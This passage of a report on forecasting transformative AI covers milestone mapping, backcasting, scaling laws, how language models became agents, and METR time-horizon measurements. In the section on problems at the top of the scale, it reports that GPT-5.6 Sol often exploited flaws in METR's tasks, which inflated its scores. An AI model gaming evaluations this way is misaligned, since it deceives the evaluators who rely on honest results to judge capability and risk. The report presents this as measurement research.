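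To collect milestones, the organisers choose an event, such as high-level machine intelligence, and ask experts what stands in its way. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. They advise against asking the machine-learning researchers to list milestones directly, since few of them have studied the question. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone, and can use a larger survey to check which milestones most experts accept.

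The experts draw arrows between the milestones to show dependencies. At a minimum, an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows further progress on the second. Experts can each draw a graph and merge the graphs in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

A milestone is chosen as a canary if many others depend on it, or if every route to an important milestone passes through it.

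Which experts to consult depends on the event. To find warning signs of election manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone would start with people who run online influence campaigns, who might explain that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language researchers, linguists and biologists would then map the advances that would make bots more convincing.

#### The example of high-level machine intelligence

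Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from interviews in which 25 experts in computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields described the main limitations of machine learning. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the map shows their own hypotheses, not the experts' shared view.

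They tentatively picked three canaries:

- **Representations that allow variable binding:** the ability to attach a symbol to whatever it currently stands for, as *x* can stand for any number in algebra. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all rested on this.
- **Flexible memory:** the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it is relevant and reuse it. They expected this to unlock continual learning, among other abilities.
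- **Positing unobservables:** the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

By late 2026, AI had reached some but not all of the milestones from the interviews. The comparison below is rough because the milestones did not include tests for whether they had been reached.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grammar | AI has reached it. |
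| Reading comprehension and answering questions about images | AI has largely reached both. |
| Mathematical reasoning | AI is very strong on problems with checkable answers. |
| Acting in environments where feedback is rare or late | AI agents can complete some computer tasks that take people hours, but not reliably. |
| Flexible memory | AI can search notes and past conversations, but often misses what matters. |
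| Continual learning | AI models mostly stop learning after release, until the developer trains them again. |
| Choosing a measure of success that matches what the user wants | AI is unreliable, as the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra show. |
| Conscious perception | Researchers have no agreed test. |

The arrows are harder to judge than the milestones. Grammar and mathematical reasoning improved as developers trained large networks on huge amounts of text, without first building a separate mechanism for variable binding. Perhaps the networks learned suitable representations, in which case the arrow was right but the canary gave no visible warning. Or perhaps these abilities never depended on variable binding in the way Cremer and Whittlestone supposed. Without a test for variable binding, nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

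Flexible memory raises a similar problem. The map shows it as a likely prerequisite for acting where feedback comes late. Agents now complete some long tasks by writing notes to themselves and rereading them. Researchers could disagree about whether this is an early form of flexible memory or a way to work around the lack of it.

The biggest difficulty for the method is that language models improved at many of these abilities at about the same time. A canary is useful only if its warning comes some time before the event. Cremer and Whittlestone recognised that one advance could lead to very rapid progress on later milestones, and suggested that future maps include estimates of the time between milestones.

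They also considered whether a bad map could be worse than none, since it might direct attention to the wrong research. They decided that mapping was still worth trying, because otherwise each official or scholar would rely on private guesses, which are probably worse. They preferred to set a low threshold for calling something a canary, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. A more awkward problem is that a good map might help developers build the systems it was meant to warn about, by showing them which research to prioritise.

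### Starting from the end

Working forwards from the present soon produces too many possible branches to manage. Backcasting avoids this by starting from a single end state. Participants imagine that they already live in a particular future and explain how the world got there.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a backcasting workshop on AI that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The Long Run Institute supplied historical case studies. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress. The organisers divided them into two groups and gave each group a scenario for 2045 in which AI had made life much better.

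In *Rising Choir*, robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, people vote directly on policies through an AI system, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. If that growth began in 2025, it would average about 16% a year, which would easily make AI transformative in Karnofsky's sense. In *The Singularis*, people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony and work ten hours a week.

Each group imagined it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how this future came about. The organisers asked which actions between 2025 and 2030 had mattered most, what happened afterwards and which surprises had helped or hindered. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as though the book were real. Over lunch, the participants heard about the effects of earlier technologies, including job losses, stock market bubbles and monopolies. They revised their paths in the afternoon.

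*The Singularis* group found a fairly clear path in which patients ask for AI enhancements to treat chronic diseases and disabilities, regulators approve them as medical treatments, and they gradually develop into enhancements that exceed normal human abilities. Regulators can prepare for an early decision on this path about where to draw the line between treating an illness and improving a healthy person.

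The *Rising Choir* group spent much of the morning questioning its scenario. Participants pointed out that new technology does not always raise productivity, and doubted that countries with different laws would share one decentralised AI platform. In the afternoon, they argued that AI would be less transformative than some people expect, in effect rejecting the end state they were supposed to work backwards from.

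Backcasting is easier when participants already accept the goal. RAND had earlier used it with people committed to ending traffic deaths in the United States, but participants in the AI workshop had no shared idea of a good future. Lempert and colleagues therefore recommend letting participants write their own scenarios, even if the workshop takes two days.

Lempert and colleagues thought the historical cases had broadened the afternoon's discussion. They did not formally evaluate this, and they had no comparison group without the cases. The discussion may instead have broadened because participants had already raised their objections in the morning.

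Backcasting can show what a future would require, but not how likely it is. The organisers chose only futures they considered desirable and deliberately left out disasters. A group could also use the method to work backwards from a bad outcome, which would help planners see where they could stop it.

### Mapping disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project drew a graph to show why people disagree about the dangers of advanced AI. Its nodes include disputed premises, and its arrows show which conclusions depend on them. The researchers based the graph on published arguments and conversations with experts, and built it in software that can also calculate with probabilities.

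The map begins with general beliefs, for example about how much the evolution of the human brain can teach us about AI. These beliefs affect a section on routes to high-level machine intelligence, which include further progress in deep learning and detailed simulation of the brain. Later sections cover how quickly AI might improve after that, whether trained systems could acquire goals their developers did not intend, how safety research could help, and how people might lose control.

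If two people disagree about whether society will have time to respond to dangerous AI, they can follow the map's arrows backwards and may find that one expects a sudden jump in capability while the other expects steady progress. They can then look for evidence on that question. The map doesn't show who is right, and they may still disagree about how much each premise matters.

### Missing routes and missing steps

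All these methods rely on people, who can list only the developments they have thought of. For example, a 2016 roadmap by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, which Gruetzemacher and Paradice discuss, proposed that a machine should start with no knowledge and learn language in a simulated "kindergarten", where a scripted teacher would set tasks and give rewards. The roadmap correctly put language at the centre, but the language models that followed acquired most of their ability by predicting text that people had written, and only afterwards learned from tasks and rewards.

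A larger and more varied group of experts can reduce this problem, but experts from different fields may still share an assumption. They may also overrate the importance of their own field, as the participants did in 2009.

Omissions can make a probability too low or too high, and making the other estimates more precise doesn't correct for them. In the worked example, the chance of reaching the target was 46%. Suppose the experts overlooked a third route that would have a 20% chance once A happened, independently of the other two. The chance that all three routes fail would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the true chance of reaching the target would be 0.7 × 0.72, or about 50%. If they instead overlooked a necessary step, such as building enough power stations, and that step had an independent 80% chance of success, the true chance would be 0.455 × 0.8, or about 36%.

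Researchers have checked few of these maps against later events, so there is little evidence about which method works best. Vague milestones and arrows make checking difficult, as the example of variable binding shows. Mapmakers could make it easier by attaching a test to each milestone, stating whether each arrow means "necessary" or merely "helpful", and recording in advance what they expect to happen first. If the map was wrong, people could then find the faulty part and redraw it.

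## How has language processing driven AI capabilities?

Most of the general ability of today's AI systems comes from training a network to predict the next word in a text. The experts in the 2020 Delphi study gave language a low priority, but developers have since made language models the starting point for systems that write software, solve mathematical problems, operate computers and control robots. How much more progress this approach can bring depends partly on why it has worked so far.

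### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually follows.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

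loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(correct token | earlier tokens)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gives only 1%, the loss is about 4.6.

Many kinds of knowledge lower the loss. A model that has picked up English grammar will give a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cupboard". It needs a fact to complete "Marie Curie was born in", and some arithmetic to complete "Tom had 12 eggs and dropped 5, so he had". A model can also memorise sentences that appear often, but this doesn't help with new ones.

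Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues suggested in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that a model learns to do many tasks because this improves its predictions. They looked for signs of this in GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, before giving it any examples of the tasks. To classify a film review, for instance, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Results on such tests improved steadily as GPT-1 trained on more text. This supports the hypothesis, although a model could classify many reviews from a few telling words without understanding much else.

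Text is also unusually convenient to learn from. Older methods needed people to label thousands of examples for each task, but in next-word prediction the text itself contains the answers. Text also covers a wide range of subjects. The training data for Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, was about 55% web pages, 30% books, 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia.

### The scaling law

By 2022, developers knew that larger models predicted text better, but they were unsure how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

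loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, because a writer's choice of words can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The values of A, B, a and b come from the fit.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly a trillion words. The table shows the formula's results for Chinchilla, first with the original values and then with a later correction.

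| Part of the loss | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Limited size (A/N^a) | 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083 | 482.0 / (70 billion)^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| Limited data (B/D^b) | 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163 | 2,085.4 / (1.4 trillion)^0.3658 = 0.075 |
| *Total, before rounding the parts* | 1.937 | 1.974 |

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. On the original fit, even a perfect predictor would give it only about 18%.

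Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The DeepMind team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents had also made the published formula worse. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

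The two fits give Chinchilla nearly the same total loss but imply different ratios of training text to model size. In the original fit, limited data adds about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited size does, so the optimal ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. In the corrected fit, the two contributions are nearly equal, and the optimal ratio is about 20. Chinchilla was trained at about that ratio, which also agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried.

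Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but it had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, over seven points better than Gopher. But better text prediction had so far done little for advanced mathematics: in college mathematics, Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%, when guessing would give 25%.

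Researchers still use the formula, but mostly as a starting point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because it will be cheaper to run. Newer formulas can fit better. On one full collection of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) reduces the error from 0.77 to 0.41 within the range of the data, but only from 2.46 to 2.32 far outside it. All these formulas predict loss, so a forecaster still has to work out which abilities a lower loss will bring.

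### From text prediction to agents

#### Transfer to other tasks

Researchers first used text prediction to prepare models for other language tasks. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-1 to predict text in more than 7,000 unpublished books, a stage called pre-training. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on labelled examples of each task. It set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. Its average score across eight tasks was 74.7, against 59.9 for the same network without pre-training. Pre-training helped some tasks much more than others. The score for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings rose from 30.9 to 82.0, but the score on a small test of whether one sentence followed from another rose only from 53.8 to 56.0.

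Pre-training on English also helps with computer code. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pre-trained a small model on English text and fine-tuned it on 300,000 characters of Python, a programming language. A model of the same size trained only on Python needed about 1,000 times as much Python to do equally well. Pre-training followed by further training is still the standard method in 2026.

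#### Learning from the prompt

Fine-tuning requires a new dataset for every task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few examples in the prompt could often replace that dataset for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The model continues the pattern in the examples, and its parameters stay the same.

In one test, GPT-3 had to recover 10,000 common words from versions with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with up to 100. It almost never recovered words spelled backwards, regardless of the number of examples.

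Memorisation probably doesn't explain these results, since such strings are rare in ordinary text. In a separate arithmetic test, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right when given examples, and a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. By 2025, several commercial models could process a million, so a user could supply a whole manual instead of a few examples.

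#### Writing code

Training on public code gave language models a way to act on computers. OpenAI trained a GPT model further on code from GitHub and called the result Codex. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes HumanEval, which OpenAI created to test Codex, as a set of 164 Python problems, each with a written description and automatic tests. A solution counts only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

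*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that a 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt at each, and a 300-million-parameter version solved 13.2%. *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) notes that GPT-3 solved almost none. GPT-3 was nearly 600 times larger than the smaller Codex, so suitable data mattered far more than size on this task.

By 2024, the best models solved more than 90% of the problems in HumanEval, and developers moved on to longer tasks. Models can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person hours, although Kan and colleagues still found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software work.

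#### Reasoning before answering

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, which may not be enough to answer a difficult question immediately. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it do more calculation and use earlier results in later steps.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model eight worked examples that showed the reasoning as well as the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematical word problems, rose from about 18% with ordinary examples to about 57%, the best result at the time. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), adding "Let's think step by step" can also produce such reasoning with decent accuracy.

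The models could therefore already reason in steps to some degree, and the prompt led them to do so. By 2025, leading models solved nearly all GSM8K problems, and many wrote out their reasoning without a special prompt.

#### Practice on checkable problems

Developers then began to train models directly on reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

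In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published results from training a pre-trained language model with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. The company did not show the model worked solutions at this stage. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to write longer solutions and go back over its own mistakes.

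Pre-training made this reinforcement learning possible. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, but DeepSeek's model could already solve about one problem in six after pre-training on language. Reinforcement learning built on those successes, which helps explain why the systems of late 2026 are strongest on problems with checkable answers.

#### Using tools

A language model can use any tool that accepts text commands. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways to get a model to use tools: describing them in the prompt, training the model on examples of their use, and rewarding the model when using them leads to success.

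Meta's Toolformer, from 2023, used the second method. The researchers had a model insert possible requests to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They ran the requests and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model on the edited text. Toolformer scored 40.4% on one set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 14.8% with the tools switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which was 26 times larger.

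An agent repeats this process, reading the result of each action and writing the next command until it considers the task complete. Reinforcement learning can reward the whole sequence. The OSWorld and GDPx scores show that agents now handle ordinary software well but still fail at the majority of demanding professional tasks.

### How far does the benefit reach?

#### Robots

Robots are a hard test, because text rarely describes how to move a hand. In 2023, Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model that had learned from images and text on the web and training it further on recordings of robots. DeepMind wrote each movement as a short string of numbers, so the model could predict movements the way it predicts words. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. RT-2 was also much larger, so web data may not explain the whole difference.

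Web data helped RT-2 decide what to do much more than it helped it learn how to do it. The model could choose a rock when asked for something to use as a hammer, although no robot recording had taught it that, but it could not make movements that were absent from the recordings.

π0.5, a 2025 system from the company Physical Intelligence, shows a similar division. It could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. When the company left web data out of the training, the robot did about as well at household chores but worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. Leaving out data from other robots reduced its performance on chores much more.

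#### Mathematics

In mathematics, most problems come from text, and a computer can check the solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Lean had too few problems to train on, so DeepMind used a language model to translate a large number into it from ordinary mathematical writing. DeepMind then trained AlphaProof on them with reinforcement learning.

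At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini language model scored 35 points working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. Strong results therefore did not require Lean, though human graders had to check Gemini's proofs.

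#### Proteins and games

Some of the most impressive AI systems were trained without human language. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, learned from about 170,000 known structures and from databases of related proteins. In a blind contest in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. It still borrowed methods from language research. Its network used attention, which had become prominent in machine translation, and it was trained partly to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as some language models fill in missing words.

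Game-playing systems can generate as much data as they need, because a computer can simulate the game exactly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and Hernandez and colleagues put the number of games it played at 140 million. They also note that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had over 10,000 years of practice.

Training on language is most useful where a task has little data of its own. Hernandez and colleagues found this even within their experiment on code. With plenty of Python, their smallest models did better if they had never trained on English, because pre-training had made them adapt poorly. The researchers did not establish whether larger models would have the same problem.

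### Does language matter in itself?

Researchers disagree about whether language has special value for training AI or was only the largest convenient source of data. On the first view, people have already done much of the work of understanding the world, and text records the results. It contains words for useful categories, explanations that connect causes to effects, and arguments that show how to reason from one step to the next, none of which a camera records directly. On the second view, any large and varied source of data would have worked, and text happened to be available first.

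Experiments on code give some support to the second view. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the English with code in other programming languages, the benefit for Python grew about tenfold when the model had almost no Python to train on, so data close to the task was worth more than ordinary prose. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that models trained only on code scaled in nearly the same way as models trained on web text. But people write code too, and it contains many of their abstractions, so neither result shows that raw recordings of the world would work as well.

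The first view predicts that a model trained on video without words will learn how objects move but gain little ability to plan, explain or do mathematics. The second predicts that training on more video with more compute will produce broader abilities, including some that are hard to put into words, such as judging how a cloth will fold.

One video experiment from 2025 favours the second view, at least for physical skills. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video without any text, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories could then pick up and place new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The project followed ideas from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubts that language models can reach human level. Picking up objects requires little abstract reasoning, however, so the result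 doesn't contradict the first view.

For robot data, the disagreement is about how much of it text can replace. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) offers a way to measure this, with a formula for the loss after pre-training on an amount of data p and fine-tuning on an amount f:

loss = (A/p^a + G) / f^b + E

G is the "transfer gap" between the two kinds of data. As p grows, A/p^a shrinks towards zero, but G remains. Enough pre-training can therefore make up for a shortage of fine-tuning data if G is close to zero, but not if G is large.

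Results from RT-2 and π0.5 suggest that training on web data helps robots much more with recognising objects than with movement. If so, better language models alone won't produce capable robots, and companies will also need far more recordings of movement or much better simulators. Those robots may still depend on language for their plans, or they could eventually learn to plan from video and experience.

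Researchers could test this by pre-training one network on text and another of the same size on silent video, with equal compute. They could then fine-tune both on robot tasks, some that mainly require dexterity and some that require a long plan, and measure how much robot data each kind of pre-training saves. Both views are consistent with video saving more data on the dexterity tasks. If it also saved more on the planning tasks, that would be strong evidence that language was only the first large source of data.

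## Could scaling up present methods be enough?

The most direct path to transformative AI is for developers to keep training larger models on more data with more compute, improving the details as they go. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists this as one of four routes for future progress. The paper concerns the step from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations of people, but all four routes could also start from the systems of late 2026.

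- **Scaling:** developers add compute, data and model size to roughly the same kind of system.
- **New paradigms:** researchers replace the current design or training method with a different one.
- **Collectives of agents:** many agents divide up the work and achieve together what none could alone.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones.

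Developers can follow several routes at once, and progress on one can speed up the others. Scaling is the easiest to forecast because it is the only one with a long record of data.

Whether scaling is enough depends on what counts as the present method. Developers now pre-train a model, train it further with reinforcement learning, let it reason before it answers, and then leave its parameters fixed. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this method will not reach human-level AI by itself. But they distinguish a paradigm shift, such as a completely new architecture, from an evolution of the current approach, such as a better memory or a way to keep learning after release. Many researchers already work on these evolutions. A sceptic who says that language models need a better memory and an optimist who expects developers to add one may therefore be predicting the same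 future. Whether scaling with such refinements will be enough remains an open question.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on this path is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

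chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

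| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

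METR (2026) published the first five values in January, after expanding its collection to 228 tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

The measured speed of the trend depends on the starting year and the set of tasks. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the earlier collection of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

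### Extending the trend to a month of work

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/12 = 13.9 to reach that length, which takes log₂ 13.9 = 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, a model would reach a one-month horizon around:

- January 2027, if the horizon doubles every 89 days
- May 2027, if it doubles every four months
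- April 2028, if it doubles every seven months

The starting point is nearly as uncertain as the speed. If horizons double every four months, and the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the lower end of its interval, a model would reach a one-month horizon in October 2027. If the true horizon was 66 hours, a model should have reached a one-month horizon in July 2026.

So far, progress has been faster than the slowest of these trends predicted. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had made that prediction look much too conservative to her, although she did not take the model's exact score literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

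A month-long horizon would not amount to transformative AI. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, because the people it pays are new to the project. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't do everything an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks also come from a few technical fields, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

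### Problems at the top of the scale

METR warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. To measure a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, but the best models now complete most of its tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and estimated how long the rest would take. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

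Cheating makes the problem worse. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the model often exploited flaws in the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 began near the bottom of that easy stretch, so part of the growth since 2023 may have been easier to achieve. But progress remained fast after the easy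 stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and nine months later Opus 4.5 reached a horizon more than five times as long, a doubling roughly every 3.7 months.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported its new results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

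This contrast matters more to the scaling path than the exact length of the horizon does. If the skills models learn from problems with checkable answers carry over to choosing a research question or judging an argument, more of the present training could bring models much closer to transformative AI. If those skills don't carry over, models could pass every test that has an answer key and still depend on people for much of their work.

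### How much reliability does the path need?

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to someone who checks its work and discards the failures, but much less useful to a company that wants to send the result straight to a customer. According to the discussion of *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, the success rate needed for unsupervised commercial use is between 95% and 99.9%.

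METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reports that METR's original figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points set the curve's steepness at k = 0.81, which gives a 95% horizon of less than four minutes. If the steepness stays the same, every model's 80% and 95% horizons are about 2.5 and 5.2 doublings behind its 50% horizon. The table applies these gaps to a month of work, again starting from Opus 4.6.

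| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Four months | May 2027 | March 2028 | February 2029 |
| Seven months | April 2028 | September 2029 | May 2031 |

If the trend continues, requiring higher reliability delays the milestone by between seven months and about three years, but does not rule it out. The last column is the least certain because METR does not publish horizons for very high success rates, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. The two published horizons have historically grown at about the same rate, but a commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% horizon had recently grown faster. That could mean that noise had inflated the latest values, or that reliability was falling behind.

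Repeated attempts don't solve the problem by themselves. GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would not have helped with those. If each attempt had instead had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four would have succeeded 94% of the time. The user would also need a way to recognise the successful attempt.

### Do the gains reach real work?

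AI companies now publish some figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help in 2026.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve can turn these rates into rough horizons. If the midpoints of the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. By this measure, agents do far worse on real research than on METR's tasks, where the best models had passed 16 hours by May. They are improving at a similar speed on both.

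Reliability looks much worse. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These figures are only a rough guide, because both are far below the range OpenAI reported, but they are consistent with the writer Ramez Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that real-world horizons at 80% success are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, that they grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected, and that the gap is widening.

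Naam is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to how much of a job an agent can do. His argument that progress itself is slow is weaker, because success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to give harder work to better agents. Seven months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend either way.

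### A second measure of the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work.

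METR recently used the index to study progress inside Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same speed.

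Both measures indicate that progress has not slowed, but they are less independent than they look because both rely mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

The reasons for the acceleration complicate the case for scaling. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, in October 2025, that that year's gains had also come largely without bigger training runs, as developers used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Refinements to the methods have therefore recently contributed at least as much as scale, and a forecast based on compute alone would have missed part of the progress.

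### How long can the inputs keep growing?

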